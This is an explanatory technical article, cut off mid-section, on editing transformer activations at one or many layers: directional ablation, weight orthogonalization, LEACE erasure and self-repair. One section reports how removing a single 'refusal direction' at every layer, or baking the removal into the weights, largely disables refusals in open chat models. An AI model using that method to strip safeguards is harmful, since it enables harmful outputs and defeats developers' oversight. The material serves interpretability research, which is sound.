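# Interventions at many layers of a neural network when it is unclear where a computation happens

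## What does it mean to intervene at one layer, several layers or every layer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Almost all are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers. While a model runs, researchers can edit its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They do this to change the model's behaviour without retraining it, or to learn which internal quantities the behaviour depends on.

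Researchers sometimes have good reason to intervene at one particular layer. Often, though, nobody knows which layer performs the computation, so they intervene at several layers or all of them. Whether this is a sensible precaution depends on how the layers pass information to one another.

### The residual stream

The model first cuts its text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. A layer, meaning one block of the transformer, has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer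 Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream, and the name stuck. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update in two steps, where $x^{(l)}$ is a token's stream as it enters layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}), \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}^{(l)})$$

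MLP is the feed-forward part. Attn also takes the streams of earlier tokens as input, which the formula omits for brevity. At any depth, the stream is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Anything a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a late layer can read what an early one wrote dozens of layers before. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in neurons that read a pattern from the stream and write its negative back. An edit to the stream likewise reaches every later layer but no earlier one.

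### Directions, and three things to do with them

Most interventions rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reviews. Under this hypothesis, a model encodes a feature as a linear subspace of its activations, in the simplest case a single direction. A direction is a unit vector that researchers take to stand for a concept or a behaviour. The further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present.

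Take the sentiment of film reviews. To find a direction for it, run the model on a few hundred favourable reviews and as many hostile ones, record the stream at layer $l$ on the last token of each, average the two groups separately and subtract:

$$r^{(l)} = \mu_{+}^{(l)} - \mu_{-}^{(l)}, \qquad \hat{r}^{(l)} = r^{(l)} / \lVert r^{(l)} \rVert$$

This is the difference of means, the most common way to build a steering vector in language models according to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026). Researchers at EleutherAI, an open AI research group, proved that it is the safest choice when you don't know how the model represents the concept. Suppose the model has a linear readout of its own version of the concept, with coefficients $\beta$, and assume only that this readout predicts the labels better than a constant guess. Then $\beta$ must have a positive inner product with $r$, so a push along $r$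 always moves the readout the right way. Any other direction has a component at right angles to $r$, and for some $\beta$ that meets the assumption, that component moves the readout the wrong way.

The guarantee holds even when the direction is unknown, but it doesn't help with choosing the layer, because it assumes that the edit happens where a readout exists. The recipe also gives a different vector at each layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a direction that rotates across a run of adjacent layers, and so computes its projections separately for each layer. Arditi and colleagues instead tried the candidate directions from all layers, picked the one that worked best and removed it at every layer. Both methods act at many layers, but they differ in how much they assume a concept's direction changes between layers.

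Directional ablation removes a direction from an activation by subtracting the activation's component along it. Steering instead adds a chosen vector $v$ at some strength $\alpha$, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha v$. Low-rank representation fine-tuning trains the edit instead of computing it from averages. An optimiser adjusts a small change to the activations, within a subspace of a few dimensions, while the model's weights stay fixed.

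All three can act at one layer, in a band of layers, or at every layer. An intervention is layer-agnostic if it is applied at every layer without any claim about which layer matters. A single study can make different choices for different kinds of edit. Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at all layers and token positions but added it only at the layer they extracted it from. Vectors added at several layers accumulate in the stream, but removing a component again has no effect if it is already gone.

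### Readable, written, used

Asking where a computation happens can mean asking where information is readable, where it is written, or where it is used. Information is readable at a layer if a simple classifier, usually a linear probe, can recover it from the activations there. A layer writes the information if its own output adds it to the residual stream. A layer uses the information if what that layer computes, and ultimately what the model outputs, depends on it. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another to see whether the output changes accordingly.

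The residual stream carries forward what each layer writes, so a concept can be readable at far more layers than those that write or use it. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. A concept is therefore linearly readable at a layer exactly when the class means differ there, but this difference doesn't show that the network uses the concept at that layer.

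The layer where a feature is easiest to read can be far from the layers where an edit to it carries through to the last layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had a language model write both sides of 28 conversations between research partners of four levels of expertise, with no credentials stated, and then probed the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B for the partner's level. Probe accuracy was highest at layer 8, at 0.79 against a chance level of 0.25, and fell to near chance by layer 40. They then added the activation difference between two matched conversations at a single layer and measured how much of it reached a readout at the last layer. The share rose from 0.01 at layer 8 to 0.86 at layer 36. Some of that rise comes from the method, because the share must approach one as the edit gets closer to the readout, and the readout is itself a probe. However, a random vector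 of the same size produced no comparable rise, and a check without any probe put the transition at a similar depth. The results come from one model and a small synthetic corpus.

Probes can work best at layers where interventions have no effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count objects. In the middle layers, transplanting the activation of one object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same kind of token with more than 90% accuracy, but transplanting its activation had no effect.

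Even a careful test of whether a model uses some information can mislead when it intervenes on one layer at a time. In BERT, an older language model, probes read a word's part of speech best in the earlier layers. Yet when *LEACE* erased it from single layers, the model's predictions changed only mildly until layer 8 and suffered most at layer 11. The paper concludes that the causal effect is concentrated around layer 11. But later layers may also work out the part of speech again from the surrounding words. If so, erasing it early would do little harm even if the early information normally mattered. Something similar could happen in other networks. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a property and found it nearly as readable as before within one attention sub-layer. This result measures only readability, so it doesn't show whether the representation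 was recomputed or new.

Researchers sometimes decide which layers to intervene on by how well they can read the behaviour from each layer. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes a method that steers at every layer whose vector, used as a classifier on the data it came from, reaches an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.7. In a model like the one Okamoto and Sarti studied, this rule could favour layers where an edit has almost no effect.

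### One layer's work or many layers' work

Suppose that only layer 5 writes a concept into the residual stream, along some direction, and only layer 20 uses it. Removing that direction works equally well anywhere between the two layers, but does nothing before layer 5, where the concept hasn't been written yet, or after layer 20, which has already used it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a simple model of this kind, in which one direction carries an effect at every layer between some layer *a* and some layer *b*. A single-layer sweep, which repeats an intervention at each layer alone and compares the effects, would find a plateau between those two layers. The plateau would show where the information travels, but not which of the layers in between, if any, do anything with it.

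Now suppose that layers 5, 12 and 18 each write a share of the signal along the direction, and that layers 10, 15 and 20 each use what has been written by then. Removing the direction at any single layer misses some of this signal. For example, removing it at layer 11 doesn't affect layer 10's use of it or remove what layers 12 and 18 write later. A sweep that tests one layer at a time might therefore show a weak effect at every layer, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the direction hardly matters.

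There is some evidence that real influence can be spread across layers. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how an instruction in the prompt changes what each layer adds to the residual stream. The changes appeared at many depths but were uneven, with layers that changed broadly alternating with layers where almost nothing changed beyond the first few tokens of the question. These measurements cover what each layer writes to the stream, but they don't show how many of those contributions the model goes on to use.

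### The hedging argument

One reason to intervene at every layer is that the right layer for steering is rarely known in advance, as Robertson, Zhu and colleagues note in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026). They found that it depends heavily on the concept. Searching for it takes compute, since their default search runs 50 trials per concept and each trial requires generating text and having another model grade it.

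Searching for the best single layer may not settle where to intervene, because the best layer can differ between inputs. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) searched for the best steering layer for each input separately, across 13 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's persona and risky tendencies. On average, an input's best layer was 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in a 32-layer model and 6.5 layers from it in a 40-layer model. Steering each input at its own best layer improved the effect by 55% and 86% respectively. Those gains are an upper bound, since the researchers picked each layer after seeing which one worked, but the spread of best layers is hard to dismiss.

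In its strongest form, the argument for editing every layer is that this includes the responsible layer for every input, without a search. If that layer is unknown, an edit at a single layer may miss it, and if it differs between inputs, the edit will miss it for some of them, however long the search. When several layers share the computation, an edit at one of them may affect only part of it.

This seems right as a claim about location. For the intervention to work, though, the edit must also have the right direction at the layers that matter, which is doubtful where directions rotate, and it must do little harm at the other layers. Limiting the harm is harder with steering, because each extra layer adds to the total dose, the summed size of all the changes. Based on their own data, Gadgil and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the best layer for each input and concentrated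 on steering only at that layer, partly to avoid interactions between edits at several places.

### Four meanings of "robust"

The obvious hope for an intervention spread over many layers is that it will be robust. "Robust" can mean at least four things here, and each needs its own evidence.

One kind of robustness is tolerance of a wrong choice of layer. Robertson and colleagues scored steering over many combinations of layer and strength, and found that it worked well over a broad range of combinations for some concepts but only a narrow range for others. Intervening at every layer removes the choice of layer, so it should be robust in this way, though the strength of the intervention still needs tuning.

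Another is resistance to self-repair, in which later components partly make up for one that an experimenter has removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model and saw a later one increase its contribution to the answer. Testing for this requires measuring what the later layers do after the edit. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that earlier edits leave more layers in which to correct the disturbance.

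Robustness can also mean reliability across prompts and models, which calls for tests on many of both. This kind of robustness is easy to confuse with tolerance of the wrong layer. Robertson and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations typically used one layer and one strength, or a small set of layers and strengths, for all concepts. A poor score could then come from a weak vector or from a bad choice of layer or strength, and the evaluation does not show which.

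Finally, an intervention may not survive further training or a deliberate attempt to recover what it removed. Tests on a model with fixed weights do not measure this, however many prompts they include. *LEACE* raises the possibility that a network trained with linear erasure in place could learn to encode the concept in a nonlinear form that the eraser would not remove, but leaves the question open.

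## What does removing a direction at every layer do?

Directional ablation takes one number out of an activation and leaves the rest alone. Any activation $x$ splits into a part that lies along the unit vector $r$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$x = r(r\cdot x) + x_{\perp}$$

The dot product $r\cdot x$ measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Directional ablation subtracts the first part and keeps the second:

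$$x' = x - r(r\cdot x)$$

Since $r$ has length one, $r\cdot x' = r\cdot x - r\cdot x = 0$, so $x'$ has no component along $r$. Of all the points with this property, $x'$ is the nearest to $x$, because the shortest way to remove a component along $r$ is to move along $r$.

Suppose again that we want to remove the direction for the sentiment of film reviews, but that each activation has only three numbers. Let the direction be $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the activation be $x = (1, 2, 3)$. Then $r\cdot x = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$, and subtracting $2.2r = (1.32, 1.76, 0)$ from $x$ leaves $(-0.32, 0.24, 3)$.

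Suppose this is one token's residual stream as it enters layer 11, and that layer 11 adds $(0.5, 0, 1)$. The stream becomes $(0.18, 0.24, 4)$, and its component along $r$ is back at 0.3. All of it comes from layer 11, whose output has a component of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ along $r$. Subtracting the stream's component along $r$ again after layer 11 gives $(0, 0, 4)$.

Something like this happens in *looped* transformers, which send the stream through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) removed the direction of a concept that the answer depended on. In the model Ouro, removing it in the second loop alone left all 42 answers unchanged, and the paper's explanation is that later loops derive the concept again. Removing it at all the chosen layers left only 71% of answers unchanged. But removing ten directions instead of one left only 6 of the 42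 answers unchanged, even when they were removed in the second loop alone. In another looped model, Huginn, ablating the last stretch of layers had exactly the same effect as ablating every stretch. So intervening at more layers matters only where something writes the component back and something later reads it.

To keep the component out of the stream throughout, Arditi and colleagues subtract it at two points in each layer, where the stream enters and between the attention and feed-forward parts. Without the second subtraction, the feed-forward part could read any of the component that the attention part had just added. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) adds a third subtraction at the layer's output. Because one layer's output is the next layer's input, this makes a difference only after the last layer, where it removes the component from what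 the final scoring matrix reads.

Both studies also intervene at every token, because attention moves information between tokens and the model may store it in unexpected places. For example, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) removed a sentiment direction only at the commas, and accuracy at classifying sentiment fell by 18%. The paper estimates that nearly half of the direction's total effect on the task passed through the commas, although commas express no sentiment.

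### The same edit, made in the weights

Weight orthogonalization changes the weights once and gets the same result as ablating the direction from the activations, which requires extra arithmetic on every token.

The attention part and the feed-forward part of a layer each end in a matrix $W$ that writes to the stream. If $h$ is the result that the part has computed internally, it adds $Wh + b$ to the stream, where $b$ is a fixed bias (many models have none). Weight orthogonalization subtracts the component along $r$ from every column of $W$ and from the bias:

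$$W' = W - r(r^{\top}W), \qquad b' = b - r(r\cdot b)$$

The embedding matrix, which supplies each token's first vector, needs the same change, as does the positional embedding matrix if the model has one. The matrices that read from the stream stay unchanged.

To prove that the two methods agree, we compare two runs of the model on the same text. Let $P = I - rr^{\top}$, so that $x' = Px$, $W' = PW$ and $b' = Pb$. Run A uses the original weights and ablates the stream after every write, while run B uses the orthogonalized weights and ablates nothing. We need to show that after every write the two runs have the same stream at every token, with no component along $r$.

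The first write in run A is the token's embedding $e$, which ablation turns into $Pe$. In run B the embedding matrix already contains $Pe$. Adding a positional embedding $p$ doesn't change this, since $P(e + p) = Pe + Pp$.

*Every later write.* Suppose the claim holds up to some point, and call a token's stream there $x$. The next part of the network reads the same streams in both runs through the same weights, so it computes the same $h$. Run A then adds its output and ablates:

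$$P(x + Wh + b) = Px + PWh + Pb = x + W'h + b'$$

The last step uses $Px = x$, which holds because $x$ has no component along $r$. The right-hand side is the stream in run B. The left-hand side is $P$ times a vector, so it has no component along $r$. The claim therefore holds after this write and, by induction, after every write up to the last layer. The scoring matrix gets the same input in both runs, so it gives the same output.

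In the toy example, orthogonalizing layer 11 changes its output from $(0.5, 0, 1)$ to $(0.32, -0.24, 1)$. Adding this to $(-0.32, 0.24, 3)$ gives $(0, 0, 4)$, the same result as before.

Arditi and colleagues give the algebra for one write to the stream and conclude that their measurements with one method apply exactly to the other. This equivalence depends on removing $r$ from everything written to the stream. An overlooked bias of $(0, 0.5, 0)$ would add 0.4 along $r$ at every token. Normalizing the stream before a layer reads it preserves the equivalence, since the normalization acts on identical inputs in both runs. But rescaling a layer's output before adding it to the stream can break the equivalence. For example, $(0.32, -0.24, 1)$ has no component along $r$, but if the model doubled the second coordinate, it would become $(0.32, -0.48, 1)$, which has a component of $-0.192$ along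 $r$.

### When each layer has its own direction

The proof also needs the same $r$ everywhere, and this is easy to miss when directions come from each layer separately. Suppose layer $l$ has its own direction $r_l$, with $P_l = I - r_lr_l^{\top}$. Ablating the stream after the layer gives $P_l(x + Wh + b)$. Changing only that layer's weights gives $x + P_l(Wh + b)$. The second minus the first is

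$$x - P_lx = r_l(r_l\cdot x)$$

which is whatever the earlier layers left along $r_l$. Those layers had their own directions cleared, not this one.

Suppose layer 11's direction is $s = (0, 1, 0)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $r$. The stream enters as $(-0.32, 0.24, 3)$, with no component along $r$, and layer 11 writes $(0.5, 0, 1)$. This output has no component along $s$, so the weight edit, which orthogonalizes layer 11 against $s$, changes nothing, and the stream leaves with 0.24 along $s$. The activation edit, which ablates $s$ from the stream, removes that component and gives $(0.18, 0, 4)$. This result still has 0.108 along the old direction $r$, so ablating one layer's direction doesn't keep the stream clear of another layer's direction.

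A change to the weights could remove all of the directions, but only by orthogonalizing every writing matrix against all of them. In an 80-layer model, that could mean removing 80 dimensions rather than one. It would also remove each direction at layers where the original recipe left it alone, so it would be a stronger intervention than the original.

Removing two directions one after the other at a single layer raises the same difficulty. *LangFIR* (2026) does this with features specific to one language, subtracting their projections from the stream in sequence. This clears both directions only if they are at right angles. For example, removing $r$ and then $s$ from $(1, 2, 3)$ leaves $(-0.32, 0, 3)$, which still has a component of $-0.192$ along $r$. Despite any such remainder, removing the top two features for a language, layer by layer in Llama 3.1 8B, raised the model's loss (its prediction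 error) selectively on text in that language. The effect in late layers was weaker for Chinese than for the other languages tested.

### One layer's direction, removed everywhere

The best-known use of directional ablation is the 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues. In each of 13 open chat models, removing one direction everywhere sharply reduced refusals, and adding it at its source layer alone made the models refuse even harmless requests. The depth of that layer varied widely, from layer 21 of 80 in one model to layer 62 of 80 in another. The table gives the source layer for the largest model of each family and the change in two benchmark scores, in percentage points, after weight orthogonalization. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

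| Model | Source layer | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | +0.1 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | −0.1 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

These losses are smaller than one might expect from an edit to every layer. The drop on TruthfulQA may not reflect damage to the model's other abilities, since the questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, which a model that refuses less would naturally answer differently. Some smaller models lost more, such as Qwen 7B, which fell 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

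Another comparison in the same study helps explain why removing the direction at every layer increases the loss so little. The researchers also tried subtracting the difference-of-means vector at just one layer, which reduced refusals about as much. They measured each model's loss on its own answers to ordinary instructions. For Llama-3 8B, the loss was 0.195 without any intervention, 0.213 with ablation at every layer, and 0.441 with subtraction at one layer. Ablation removes only the component each activation has along the direction, which is 2.2 for the $x$ of the toy example and might be 0.1 for another activation. Subtracting a fixed 2.2 would bring the first component to zero but the second to $-2.1$, a value the model may never have produced before. The number of layers an intervention changes is therefore a poor guide to how much it disturbs the model.

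*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) later found directional ablation less reliable in four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ablation typically lowered their scores on benign reasoning benchmarks by 5–30% in relative terms.

The method has also worked on a behaviour unrelated to refusal. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied how often Llama 3.3 70B asks a clarifying question instead of answering, using 100 requests with a mildly awkward premise, such as drafting an unkind message. He computed a difference of means at layer 40 from half of the requests, removed it at all 80 layers, and tested on the other half. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9. With the halves swapped, they fell from 23 of 50 to 5. The two halves gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. As in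 the refusal study, adding the direction at one layer was enough to change the behaviour. Adding it at layer 40 with different strengths and signs produced rates from 0% to 86%, compared with 40% when nothing was added.

Jalal-Kamali's reason for removing the component at all 80 layers is that later layers might write it back after a single removal. The arithmetic predicts this, but the experiment didn't include a single-layer ablation for comparison, so it can't show how many of the layers were necessary.

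In its control, removing a random direction at every layer hardly changed the rate, at 19 and 23 of 50, though it altered the wording of most answers. But activations typically have only a small component along a random direction. With 8,192 dimensions and the median activation length of 12.1 at layer 40, that component is about $12.1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.13$. The control therefore shows that removing just any direction doesn't produce the effect, but removing an equally large component along an unrelated direction might still produce it.

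A more demanding control is to ablate a direction that came from real data but failed validation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* includes this control in its study of models that give way in conversation. If removing a rejected direction also changed the behaviour, the method would be disturbing the model in some general way. Ablating at every layer can also change the model's answer to the first question, before the behaviour of interest can occur, so the study compares only questions that the model answers correctly both with and without the ablation.

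### A direction is not the whole concept

After ablation at every layer, the stream has no component along $r$, but it may still contain plenty of information about the concept. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed the direction that a linear probe had found and trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe matched the first probe's accuracy in every case tested, even after Jiang removed all of the first probe's directions rather than just one.

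Let $d$ be the difference between the two class means, and let $w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length one. Removing $w$ leaves a difference of $d - w(w\cdot d)$, which is zero only if $d$ and $w$ lie along the same line. They usually don't, because a probe's weights also depend on correlations between features. *LEACE* proves that a concept stays linearly readable as long as the class means differ, so a second probe can still read the concept after $w$ is removed.

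Removing the difference of means erases a two-class concept in this sense at the layer where researchers computed the means. At other layers, the means may differ along a different direction. When the intervention covers every layer, the activations at the source layer also no longer match those the researchers measured, because its input has already passed through edited layers. Ablating one direction at every layer can therefore change a behaviour strongly while leaving the concept readable at almost every layer.

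A researcher can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that the model doesn't need a concept because ablation has little effect. Jiang repeated the tests with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats the process on what is left. Using random subspaces of the same size for comparison, Jiang found that representations that had looked irrelevant carried most of the task. So a null result from ablating one direction is weak evidence that the model doesn't need the concept, whether the ablation covers one layer or all of them.

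### The LEACE eraser

Erasing a concept completely, at many layers, calls for an eraser that does little other damage. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is an attempt at one. Let $X$ be the activations at some layer and $Z$ the concept's labels, and let $\Sigma_{XX}$ be the covariance of the activations and $\Sigma_{XZ}$ their covariance with the labels. Equal class means amount to $\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Among all linear edits (with a constant allowed) that achieve this, the LEACE eraser changes the activations least on average:

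$$x' = x - W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$$

Here $W$ is a *whitening* matrix, not a layer's weights as before. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, without correlations. The superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which extends the idea of an inverse to matrices that don't have one. From right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, whitens, uses the projection $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ to keep only the subspace that correlates with the labels, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from $x$.

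With two classes the formula reduces to something close to directional ablation. Write $d$ for the difference between the class means and $\mu$ for the overall mean:

$$x' = x - d\,\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{+}(x-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{+}d}$$

Directional ablation with a difference of means also moves the activation along $d$, but it reduces the component along $d$ to zero. LEACE removes only the part of that component associated with the label and keeps the part that other features can account for.

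An example in *LEACE* has four activations with two coordinates each. The points $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 0)$ belong to one class, and $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, -2)$ to the other. The class means are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so the direction between them is the second axis, and ablation sets the second coordinate to zero. The average squared change is 2. The second coordinate equals the first plus one in the first class, and the first minus one in the second class. LEACE removes only this added or subtracted one, which turns both classes into the points $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The average squared change is 1, and the class is just as unreadable as after ablation.

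This is consistent with the earlier point that ablation is the smallest change that clears a direction, because LEACE leaves a component along the direction and only removes its dependence on the label.

Applying the eraser at a single layer can have little effect on accuracy at another task. In a test on BERT, researchers erased gender from the last layer's representation of short biographies, until a linear classifier could only guess it. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

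### Scrubbing every layer

Amnesic probing erases a concept from a model to test whether the model uses it. Before LEACE, researchers did this at one layer at a time. They used INLP, which often has to delete dozens of dimensions before a concept becomes unreadable, and doing that at several layers turned the model's output into gibberish. LEACE makes a smaller edit, which made it possible to erase a concept at every layer. The paper calls this concept scrubbing.

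Fitting an eraser for each layer on the activations of the untouched model, then switching them all on together, can fail because each eraser changes the activations that later erasers receive. Suppose the class means differ by $(2, 0)$ on entering layer 11, and layer 11 adds a further difference of $(0, 2)$ that it computes from the context. In the untouched model, the means then differ by $(2, 2)$ on entering layer 12, so an eraser fitted there removes differences along the diagonal. The eraser at layer 11 removes the first difference. If layer 11 still adds the second, the difference on entering layer 12 is $(0, 2)$. Orthogonal removal along the diagonal leaves $(-1, 1)$, and the concept is readable again. LEACE would also fail, since it too can only move activations along the diagonal.

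Concept scrubbing avoids this by fitting the erasers in order:

1. Compute the input to the first layer for a large sample of labelled tokens.
2. Fit an eraser on these activations and apply it to them at once.
3. Run the layer on the erased activations to get the input to the next layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last layer.

Each eraser is thus fitted to the activations it will receive in use. But the erasers depend on one another, so if a researcher switches some off, the rest may no longer fit. Storing the activations between steps took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them at each step saves that space, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

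Applying LEACE repeatedly also caused a problem that might not appear with a single application. LEACE can lengthen an activation, which orthogonal projection never does, and at certain layers of some models the activations grew until the output was no longer a number. The researchers fixed this by mixing in just enough of an orthogonal eraser to stop the total variance from growing, and the mixture still erases the concept.

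They scrubbed parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from seven language models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and about four million more to test them. For comparison, they also erased a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, and tried spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal eraser that makes the concept equally unreadable but ignores correlations between features. The results are in bits per byte of text, where lower means better prediction. The last row is the score of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token.

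| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

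*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. That seems a fair reading for LLaMA 7B. Scrubbing raised its loss by 1.04 bits per byte, a little under half the increase that would come from ignoring context altogether, and random erasure did not raise its loss.

The size of the effect is harder to trust. SAL and LEACE remove the same linear information, yet LLaMA 7B's loss is 3.24 bits with SAL and 1.73 with LEACE. The extra 1.5 bits must come from other things that SAL damages. The paper draws this conclusion about SAL, but LEACE may also damage other things, since nobody knows how much a perfect eraser would raise the loss. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a table of token frequencies would. A model that had lost only grammatical information shouldn't do worse than one that ignores context, so part of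 the loss in those three models probably comes from activations that the network can't process properly.

As in the clarification study, random erasure doesn't settle the question, because it may well remove far less variance than erasing the part-of-speech subspace does. If the random subspace has 17 dimensions, as in the paper's tests on BERT, it holds on average 17/4,096, or about 0.4%, of the variance in LLaMA 7B's residual stream.

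The edit also acts in a different place than in directional ablation, which removes the direction from the stream itself. The algorithm as written replaces a layer's whole input, but in the experiments the researchers placed each eraser right after the normalization at that input. In these models, the normalized copy goes only to the layer's own computation. Each layer therefore read a scrubbed copy, while the stream itself presumably still carried part-of-speech information past every layer.

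### Every layer against one layer at a time

In the same paper's single-layer tests on BERT, erasing parts of speech with LEACE did the most damage at layer 11, while using INLP instead had the largest effect at layer 6. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still tell parts of speech apart better than by guessing the most common one. Because INLP removed so much else, we can learn little about parts of speech in particular from the peak at layer 6.

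A later paper, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), supports the preference for smaller edits. It compared INLP, LEACE and mean projection, which removes the difference between class means, in three test cases. In two of them, random projections harmed the model's performance on its main task more than INLP did, so the effect of INLP couldn't be considered specific to the concept. This never happened with the other two methods. Models edited with them also recovered better in all three cases when the researchers restored the erased information from outside the model, which is consistent with little else having been removed. LEACE and mean projection gave very similar results, and the paper recommends starting with mean projection because it needs less computation. These findings call for some caution about Jiang's use of INLP, although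 his comparison with random subspaces guards against the most obvious error.

Erasing a concept at a single layer of BERT had mild effects at most layers, while scrubbing LLaMA and Pythia at every layer had large effects. This difference doesn't show that erasing at every layer removes information the network would otherwise restore, because the experiments differ in other ways. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while LLaMA and Pythia predict the next token from the text before it, and the experiments measured damage differently. Removing seventeen dimensions at every layer is also a larger edit than removing seventeen at one. A fair test would scrub one model at all layers and at each layer alone, then check after each single-layer erasure whether the concept had become readable again at later layers.

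## Do later layers undo a change made at one layer?

Jalal-Kamali removed a direction at all 80 layers because later layers might write it back after a single removal. Most of the evidence for self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a change, comes from experiments where researchers disable a whole part, such as an attention layer, and measure how much later parts compensate. Self-repair is a reason to remove a direction at every layer only if later parts write that same direction again. If they produce the same output in another way, removing the direction at more layers may not prevent the repair.

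### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. A layer's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to the logit (the score) of the model's preferred next token. Its *total effect* is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let all later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. It ought to have been at least as large, because the replacement both removes the layer's own contribution and spoils the input to later layers.

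Later layers compensated in two ways. First, a later attention layer contributed more, which the researchers named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads. In the paper's examples, the other attention layers hardly changed. Second, late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70% of the loss. When the researchers disabled layer 23, almost all of the response came from the feed-forward parts.

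A toy network in the same paper separates the two mechanisms. Its output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the part under test and $f$ is the contribution of everything after it. If $f = -x$, the later parts always cancel $x$. If $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact but replaces the missing value when $x$ is disabled, the later parts are a backup. Disabling $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, so the output alone doesn't show whether the later parts were already cancelling $x$ or only began to compensate once it was disabled.

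Later layers don't always compensate for a change to an earlier one. Disabling early layers of Chinchilla had large total effects, though those layers had almost no direct effect. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found something similar in networks that make predictions from tables of data. Performance often dropped after a layer was removed and then recovered in later layers, but in one model, TabPFN 2.5, it typically didn't recover from changes to early layers.

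It is unclear why a network would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. An earlier suggestion was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but Chinchilla was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of the network, which would make redundancy useful, but they didn't test this.

### Noisy repair with several causes

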